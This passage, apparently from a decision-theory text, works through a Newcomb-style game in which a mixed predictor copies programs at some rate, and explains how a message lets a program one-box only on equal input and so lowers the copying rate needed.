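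With $1 and $10 in the boxes, an accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to copying one time in ten, which is K/M. The mixed predictor can copy less often and still justify p1, about one time in nineteen if the pool has two programs and about one time in nine million if it has a million. The rate is lower because the message lets p1 give up the extra dollar only on equal input and take both boxes otherwise, while the one-boxer in the experiment gives up the dollar in every game. If the mixed predictor sent no message, a programmer would have to choose between always taking one box and always taking both, and one-boxing would again require copying at least one time in ten, however large the pool.
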